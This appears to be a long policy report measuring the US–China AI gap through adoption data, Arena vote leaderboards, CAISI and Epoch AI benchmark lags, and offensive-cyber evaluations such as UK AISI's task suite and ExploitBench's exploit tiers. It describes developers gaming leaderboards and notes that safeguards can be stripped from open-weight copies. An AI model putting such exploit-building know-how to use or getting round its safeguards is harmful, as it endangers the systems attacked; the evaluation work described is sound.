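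These forms of influence differ in strength. A developer who has learned to build on Qwen can move to another model with some effort. A ministry that relies on Huawei for its data centre, software updates and repairs would find it much harder to switch, and Huawei could harm it immediately by withdrawing. An official judging dependence would learn more from a list of such contracts than from a count of downloads.

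Distrust may also limit the spread of open models. JPMorganChase suggests that organisations may hesitate to adopt a model when they do not know where it came from or who is liable if it fails, so closed models may spread more slowly but last longer. It offers no figures for this, and download totals do not yet show a slowdown in the uptake of open models.

### Adoption across the economy

Market share measures whose technology people use. A separate indicator is how widely a country's own firms, factories and public services use AI, whoever made it. A country could lead on one and trail on the other, for instance if it sold chips worldwide while its own companies were slow to change how they worked.

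The historical case for watching adoption comes mainly from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. JPMorganChase cites his 2024 article *The Innovation Fallacy*. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity decide the long-run balance of power through their diffusion across many industries. Such a technology raises productivity only after firms reorganise around it and schools train large numbers of ordinary engineers. The country that manages this best grows faster for decades, and its larger economy can support larger armed forces. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of science and dominated the new chemical industry. But on Ding's account, the United States became the leading economic power because it spread machine production more widely and trained more mechanical engineers.

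If Ding is right, a lead of several months in the best model matters less than it seems, since both countries will have decades to put such models to use. His argument is a limited guide for security officials because it concerns economic growth over a generation, whereas a state can use a hacking tool against a rival within days, with only a few dozen operators. He also relies on few cases, and AI may spread faster than electricity did because most firms already have the computers they need to use it.

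China explicitly aims to spread the use of AI. In August 2025 its State Council, the country's cabinet, set targets for AI Plus, a programme to promote AI in manufacturing, science, health care, education and government. The council wants the penetration of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are poor measures of adoption because they combine devices with software agents, and a phone could count towards them even if its owner never opens its assistant. Local officials who have to report progress will also be tempted to overstate it.

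According to JPMorganChase, American companies and officials concentrate on the most capable models and expect these to win the most valuable markets, while China puts more weight on cheap models that are good enough, rapid use throughout its economy and exports of digital infrastructure. A model that is 90 per cent as capable but much cheaper may reach many more firms, and each deployment can supply data and experience for improving the next version. Brookings similarly describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, phones and robots. It attributes this partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. Chinese companies might well invest more in frontier models if they had more of both, so their emphasis on deployment is weak evidence that deployment matters more.

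Whether China is ahead on AI adoption depends on what analysts count. In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations using AI rose from 19 to 56 per cent in Greater China and from 16 to 57 per cent in North America, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which leaves the two regions effectively tied. This measure is shallow, because a firm where a few employees draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its whole business around AI.

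China is far ahead in factory automation, with 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total of 393,700. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* also cites China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with another 27 under construction, as evidence that its real advantage is deploying new technology at scale. Ding, by contrast, has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. The robots and ports are evidence against his view in manufacturing and logistics. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, since most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no general-purpose model. The robots may still help China later, because a factory that already runs on robots and sensors has more for such a model to control.

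Adoption affects national power mainly by raising productivity, and the gains have been slow to appear in national statistics. In May 2026 JPMorganChase judged that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment in AI had not yet appeared across the economy. It suggested watching the cost of running models as an earlier sign of how far they will spread. If that cost fell in one country, its firms would have reason to use AI for work that had been too expensive to automate, well before any effect showed up in GDP.

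## Leaderboards built on user votes

User numbers depend on price, advertising and habit as well as on how good a model is. A leaderboard built on blind votes removes most of those influences, because the voters do not know which models they are comparing. The best known is Arena, which researchers started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. It is now a company that, according to its *FAQ*, supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

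A visitor to Arena's website types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, chosen by the website, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and was based on 9.2 million votes.

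### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons, because a simple count of wins would favour an AI model that happened to face weak opponents. The method gives each competitor a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, A should win 60 per cent of the time. Arena computes the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes.

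Arena converts the strengths into scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the two scores are a and b, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance of winning a vote. A lead of 30 points gives a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−30/400)), or 54.3 per cent, so the higher-rated model wins about 54 votes in every 100, leaving ties aside.

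A leaderboard can rank two models that users have never compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models. This assumes transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), which Marshall doubted for military power. A single score also cannot show that one model writes better code while another explains history better, so their ranking will depend on how many users ask about code.

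### When first and second place are tied

On 22 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven more than another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. A seven-point lead means winning 51 per cent of votes. If the two models faced only each other, ruling out luck at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take roughly 9,500 decisive votes. A 30-point lead would need only about 500.

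Arena publishes a margin of error with each score and uses these margins to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could plausibly hold. For the best rank, Arena counts as ahead only the rivals whose entire score range lies above the model's own. For the worst rank, it counts every rival whose range extends above the bottom of the model's range.

Arena's leaderboard of 10 June 2026 gave a model with about 22,600 votes a margin of error of five points either way. If the leaders in November had the same margin, Carbon's true score could be anywhere from 1,522 to 1,532 and Argon's from 1,515 to 1,525. Carbon could then rank first or second and Argon anywhere from first to fourth, so Arena would treat them as tied. Their scores are seven points apart, so separating them would take margins below 3.5 points. In June, a model with a margin of three points had nearly 62,000 votes,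 more than a new model is likely to have.

These margins cover only the sampling error from a limited number of votes. They do not account for voters who ask unrepresentative questions, or for a developer that has tuned its model to please voters.

### What the votes reward

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the public version found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 95th and the public Maverick 260th. Google's updates to its model after April 2025 may explain part of the gap, but much of the experimental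 version's early rank probably came from its style.

Arena tries to correct for this with style control. It adds features of the answers, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how much each feature affects the vote and removes that effect from the scores. Arena has used the same technique against a bias towards whichever answer appears on the left. The correction works only for features that a computer can measure, so flattery and unjustified confidence are much harder to remove.

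The votes contain information about quality. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found good agreement between the votes of ordinary visitors and those of expert raters. But models then still made many mistakes that a layperson could spot, and most visitors do not ask hard questions. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat", and its *Leaderboard Changelog* puts expert-level prompts at only 5.5 per cent of the total. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well a model does long and consequential work.

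### Private testing and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers could use Arena's rules to their advantage. The researchers combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of live comparisons to identify unreleased models that appeared under code names. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its commercial rivals.

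Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4. A score is partly luck, so the highest of 27 will usually be too high even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

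LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose which score to publish will choose the one that noise has raised. Arena's stronger objection concerns the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions, and Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The margins Arena published in June 2026 imply a gain of about 13 points for 50 identical models, so its estimate seems reasonable for luck alone.

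When the versions differ, Arena sees choosing the best one as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the winning version is more capable. If it is only more charming, as the experimental Maverick seems to have been, new votes will not correct the score, because new voters will favor it for the same reason.

Developers also receive unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent, and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers had in fact counted open-weight models, and had listed fully open-source models separately at 8.9 per cent. Their two figures add up to 38.6 per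 cent, which is close to Arena's.

The data are valuable because they show developers what voters ask and like. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. They tested each copy on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another AI model judging the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against a Llama model on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
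|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Arena pointed out that no humans voted in this experiment, so the result does not show how far a developer could raise its actual score. The result still suggests that a model can get better at answering Arena's visitors without getting better at much else.

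Arena has since changed several of its practices, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it began to give more weight to comparisons involving models that appear less often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. Research reported by University of Michigan (2025) had found that Bradley-Terry rankings are accurate only when every model has a similar number of comparisons. Since September 2025 Arena has also filtered out people with abnormal voting patterns, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

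Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every score. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy since April, still allows developers to test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before release. Arena also still gives them conversation data from these tests.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

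In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that China had "nearly closed" the gap with the United States in AI performance. Its source was Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which put the American lead at 2.7 per cent. That figure compares two Arena scores from March 2026, with style control on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the lower score.

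Unlike a win rate, that percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the formula would predict the same votes, but the American lead would fall to 1.6 per cent.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | American win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Above 1,300 | Below 1,000 | More than 300 | Above 84% |
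| February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,481 to 1,493 | 34 to 46 | 55% to 57% |

The last row gives a range because Arena's November page showed scores for only some of the models. Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top 15 places, with the 15th at 1,493 points. The highest Chinese score on the page was 1,481, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap is therefore about the same as in March, and wider than in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 nearly closed it. It is also about as large as the 38 points between the two versions of Cohere's larger model, although those scores had much wider margins of error.

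The small gap is informative about commercial competition. Arena lists MiMo at about a cent per task and Gemini 4 Carbon at five cents, which fits Graylin's argument that most customers will not pay much more for a slightly better model. Stanford HAI expects cost and reliability to matter more as scores converge. It also warns that a model's place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

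### How a small gap can hide a large one

When two models both answer an easy question well, voters choose by taste and each model wins about half the time. Suppose that 5.5 per cent of prompts are hard, and that the stronger model wins 90 per cent of the votes on those and 50 per cent on the rest. It will win 52.2 per cent overall (0.055 × 90 + 0.945 × 50), a lead of about 15 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, it would lead by about 380 points. These figures assume that voters recognise the better answer to a hard question. If they can't check a proof or a piece of security advice, they may prefer the clearer explanation, and the gap will shrink further.

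Longer tasks magnify small differences in reliability that a voter would hardly notice in a short exchange. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent, then on a 100-step task where any error means failure, the first will succeed 37 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent.

Arena's scores reflect little of the recent progress in AI. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the best American score rose by 98 points, enough for the newer model to win 64 per cent of votes against the older one. Over roughly the same period, according to Stanford HAI, the success rate of AI agents on OSWorld, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from about 12 to 66 per cent. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, by then nine months old, scored one point higher than Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic charged about 60 per cent more for Fable 5.2, presumably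 because customers found it better at work that Arena's visitors rarely request.

Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents in June 2026. It scores models on signs of success and failure in longer sessions, such as whether users download the files a model produces or have to correct it. These sessions are closer to the work that matters for security, but the scoring method is still changing. Arena revised two of the component scores in September and October, and many models changed position after the second revision. A country's rise or fall on this leaderboard may therefore result from a new formula.

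Neither leaderboard shows whether a model has dangerous abilities that its developer has blocked. If a visitor asks for a working attack on some software, a model that could write one may refuse, and the visitor may well vote for a weaker model that tries, which lowers the stronger model's score. A government with access to the model without its safeguards could still use the ability, as could anyone who removed the safeguards from an open-weight copy. A high score is not evidence of such an ability either, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 led a leaderboard in 2026 but lagged in hacking tests.

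Arena's policy also excludes models that are not publicly available. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is not among the 427 models on the November leaderboard. Comparisons of countries on Arena therefore cover only the models their companies have chosen to release.

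## Test scores and the gap in months between countries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers, so an appealing style doesn't raise a model's score. But different benchmarks often give different results. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, compared Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with OpenAI's GPT-5. On one mathematics test Kimi scored 93 per cent and GPT-5 scored 92 per cent. On a set of hacking exercises Kimi scored 40 per cent and GPT-5 nearly 74 per cent. CAISI reported these scores separately, but by May 2026 it was combining such results into one number for each model and converting those numbers into a gap in months between the United States and China.

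### How many tests become one score

CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

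p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the difficulty, 73 per cent of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88 per cent of the time if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

Item response theory adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks, much as Arena's method adjusts for the strength of opponents, so it can put an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they took partly different tests. Like an Arena score, θ also hides differences between skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling θ that describes neither skill well.

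CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, and equal weight to each test within a domain. DeepSeek V4 took nine tests.

| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench (non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
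| | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Overall** | **Elo scale** | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

The bottom row uses the same Elo scale as Arena, on which one unit of θ equals about 174 points (400/ln 10). GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to one, which means GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time.

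Most of the tests in the table show a smaller difference than this, because each mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves 95, 50 and 5 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. With 14 times the odds of solving each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.6, 93 and 43 per cent of the time, for an average of 79 per cent. The real scores on PortBench, 44 and 78 per cent, are similar to these averages.

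To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's overall score against its release date and fits a straight trend line for each country, using only models that beat every earlier one from that country. The vertical distance between the lines is the difference in ability. The horizontal distance is the delay, or the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier date when the American frontier was at the same score. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

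DeepSeek V4's score has a statistical margin of error of 28 points either way. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so the margin shifts the estimated gap between countries by only about half a month either way. The choice of tests shifts the estimate much more.

### Two months or eight

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen tests after seeing V4 do poorly on them.

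Part of the disagreement comes from whether a test's questions are public. Questions on the internet may have been in a model's training data. Developers cannot train on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. Few outsiders have seen the semi-private questions of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 percentage points on these two tests, but by only 5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair.

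But V4 was also 14 points behind on the hacking test, where leaked questions could have helped it too because the problems come from a public training website. Some of the difference between the two-month and eight-month gaps therefore reflects which skills each side chose to test.

The gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. GPT-5.5's plain average over the nine tests is 14 percentage points higher than V4's. Averaging the scores within each domain first widens the gap to 20 points, because hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each and V4 did badly on both. A government worried about cyberattacks may want hacking to count for a fifth of the total or more, but there is no obvious reason for abstract puzzles to count as much as all of software engineering.

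The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It noted that the American lead had stayed roughly constant on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, whereas the two trend lines in CAISI's chart moved apart. The charts could both be right, because the Intelligence Index is capped at 100, which compresses differences near the top, while CAISI's Elo scale has no upper limit. The suspicion of bias is also hard to settle, because PortBench is kept secret so that it stays out of training data, and outsiders therefore cannot check the results.

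The choice of reference model is also open to objection. CAISI compared V4's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. It chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. This is a reasonable way to find a comparable model, but the second filter removes the most expensive American models, against which V4's price advantage would look largest. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

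Price also affects capability, because a user with a fixed budget can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. CAISI controlled how many tokens each model could use, and comparisons with equal token budgets don't show that advantage.

### GLM-5.2 and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The lag looked shorter by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released on 16 June, was about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, which security officials watch closely, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of only about four months.

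A change of tests may explain part of the fall in the gap from eight months to six. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added a second hacking test. The developer's claims were again more favourable than the government's results. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Opus 4.8.

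Small changes in procedure can also change a score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A fall from 97 to 90 per cent divides the odds of success by 3.6, slightly more than the overall difference between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6.

The main alternative to the government's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It also uses item response theory, but works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

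A point on this index has no meaning outside it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, in contrast to measures such as the length of task a model can complete. *Frontier Lag* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the index and Arena's votes. But a correlation across models of very different strength is weak evidence that the two agree on the order of the best few.

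Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch calculates the gap for each day without using trend lines. It takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. So the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

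The same rule applies to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out in the same month as DeepSeek V4. K2.6 scored 151.6 points in the results Epoch AI published in May 2026. The first American model to score more than a point higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But K2.6's score is uncertain, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. At the lower end, the first American model more than a point ahead would be GPT-5, and the lag would be just over eight months. The index is therefore compatible with the government's estimate for DeepSeek V4, although its central estimate of five months is three months shorter.

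| Estimate by | Chinese models | Scale | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests in five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Tests in four domains | About 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend line |
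| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 by trend line |

The last two rows cover the same model in the same week. The blogger scaling01 calculated a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3 from the first published results. The Intelligence Index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers have progressed quickly. The figure in each row also depends on whether the analyst counts back to the nearest American models or to a line drawn through all the record-setting ones.

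### Percentages that shrink by themselves

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was around 3 per cent by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying the gap had narrowed to two or three months.

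The gap between two models' test scores can shrink even if the weaker model is not catching up. Suppose both models improve while one stays one unit of θ ahead of the other. When the weaker model scores 50 per cent on a test, the stronger one scores 73. When the weaker reaches 90, the stronger has 96, and at 99 per cent the stronger has 99.6. The gap therefore falls from 23 percentage points to 6 and then to 0.6. On the mathematics tests in the May evaluation, both countries' models already scored high enough for the gap to shrink in this way.

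Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove a general version of this. They imagine two developers who both benefit from better chips and methods, while only one keeps raising its spending. On any smooth measure that has an upper limit and never falls as computing power grows, the gap between the two eventually disappears. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap usually persists. (It closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the computing power used in training.)

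The kind of measure an official should use depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues compare an engineer who wants accurate results on jobs of a fixed length with one who wants to hand over ever longer jobs. A cheap model will soon be good enough for the first engineer, but the second will always gain from using the best one. Similarly, a rival trying to break into one old, unpatched system needs only a model that is good enough, so being slightly behind the frontier matters little. A gap in ability may matter indefinitely if the defenders are also using better models each year.

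### What "months behind" leaves out

Every figure in the table measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Estimating how long defenders have before a rival matches today's best American model requires a forecast. scaling01 made one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Extending the Chinese trend line suggested that Chinese models would reach Mythos's score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This is nearly twice the backward-looking gap. The forecast assumes that a line through a handful of models will stay straight, and Mythos's score was itself an estimate converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

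A stronger American model does not change the backward-looking gap. If OpenAI released a model 500 points above GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 would still be level with GPT-5 and the delay would still be eight months, even though the United States would have a far better model.

Release dates also do not show when a laboratory first had a capability. The government's May comparison covered only publicly released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. Chinese laboratories also hold models before release, so only the difference between the two countries' waiting times biases the gap. scaling01 thinks that American laboratories do more safety testing, and that this could make the true lag about a month longer than the measured one.

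Rankings also depend on the timing of releases, so a model can fall in rank without getting worse. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The gap in months also doesn't show how the follower keeps up. One method is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

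An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The cause matters for interpreting the lag because a developer that depends on distillation can stay a few months behind while it can query the leader's models, but will struggle to overtake them. It also can't distill a model that outsiders can't use, so the lag behind unreleased models may be longer than the lag behind public ones.

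Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source said the release could slip into 2027 because of a US rule, in effect since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

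These are forecasts, and if the companies hope to have the restrictions lifted, they have an interest in saying that the restrictions hurt. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If the delays happen, they will show that a lag of about six months depended partly on access to American models and chips, which Washington can restrict.

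The same gap in months also means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seven-month gap equals about 8 points (14 × 7/12). If progress doubles to 28 points a year, it equals about 16. To keep the difference at 8 points, the trailing country would have to cut the gap to three and a half months.

The lag in months may already have shrunk while the gap in scores stayed about the same. From January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, and 8 points behind. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this roughly compares the two countries. An official who saw the lag fall from seven months to four would probably conclude that China was catching up, but when progress was slower, a seven-month lag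 was also about 8 points.

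## Tests of offensive cyber capability

General scores such as CAISI's and Epoch AI's can hide a lead in hacking, so governments worried about attacks on their networks test hacking separately. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has done so since 2023, and companies and universities have built similar tests.

The tests cover finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, two abilities that people often confuse. Finding a vulnerability means identifying a weakness in software, for instance by reading its code. Building an exploit means turning a known weakness into a working way to make the system do something it should not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that an attacker needs both abilities.

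Finding weaknesses and building exploits help attackers and defenders to different degrees. A company that finds a weakness in its own software can repair it without building an exploit, though an exploit would prove that the weakness is real. An attacker often does not need to find the weakness, because a published repair reveals what was wrong. Customers who have not yet installed the repair are still exposed, and a model that builds exploits quickly leaves them less time to install it.

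### Graded tasks

UK AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of short, self-contained tasks. Typically the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof of success. The tasks fall into four levels, based on the experience a person would need to complete them. The table shows the 70 tasks, out of 96 in the full suite, that UK AISI uses to compare models over time.

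| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, expert-level scores depend on few tasks. With eight tasks, mastering one more raises the average by 12.5 percentage points.

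UK AISI also converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, UK AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. The horizons are approximate, because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

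Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded these trends, but the suite was too easy to show by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit makes the trend comparable over time, but the measured time horizons are too low.

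### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the building of an exploit into 16 checkpoints in five tiers, so it can show how close a failed attempt came, unlike a benchmark that records only success or failure. It uses 41 weaknesses in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. V8 is a hard target, and Google has offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these weaknesses.

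| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code |
| 4 | Its input triggers the fault, for example by crashing the faulty version but not the repaired one |
| 3 | It can control the fault, but only inside V8's protective boundary |
| 2 | It can read or change memory beyond that boundary |
| 1 | It can take over the program and run code of its choice |

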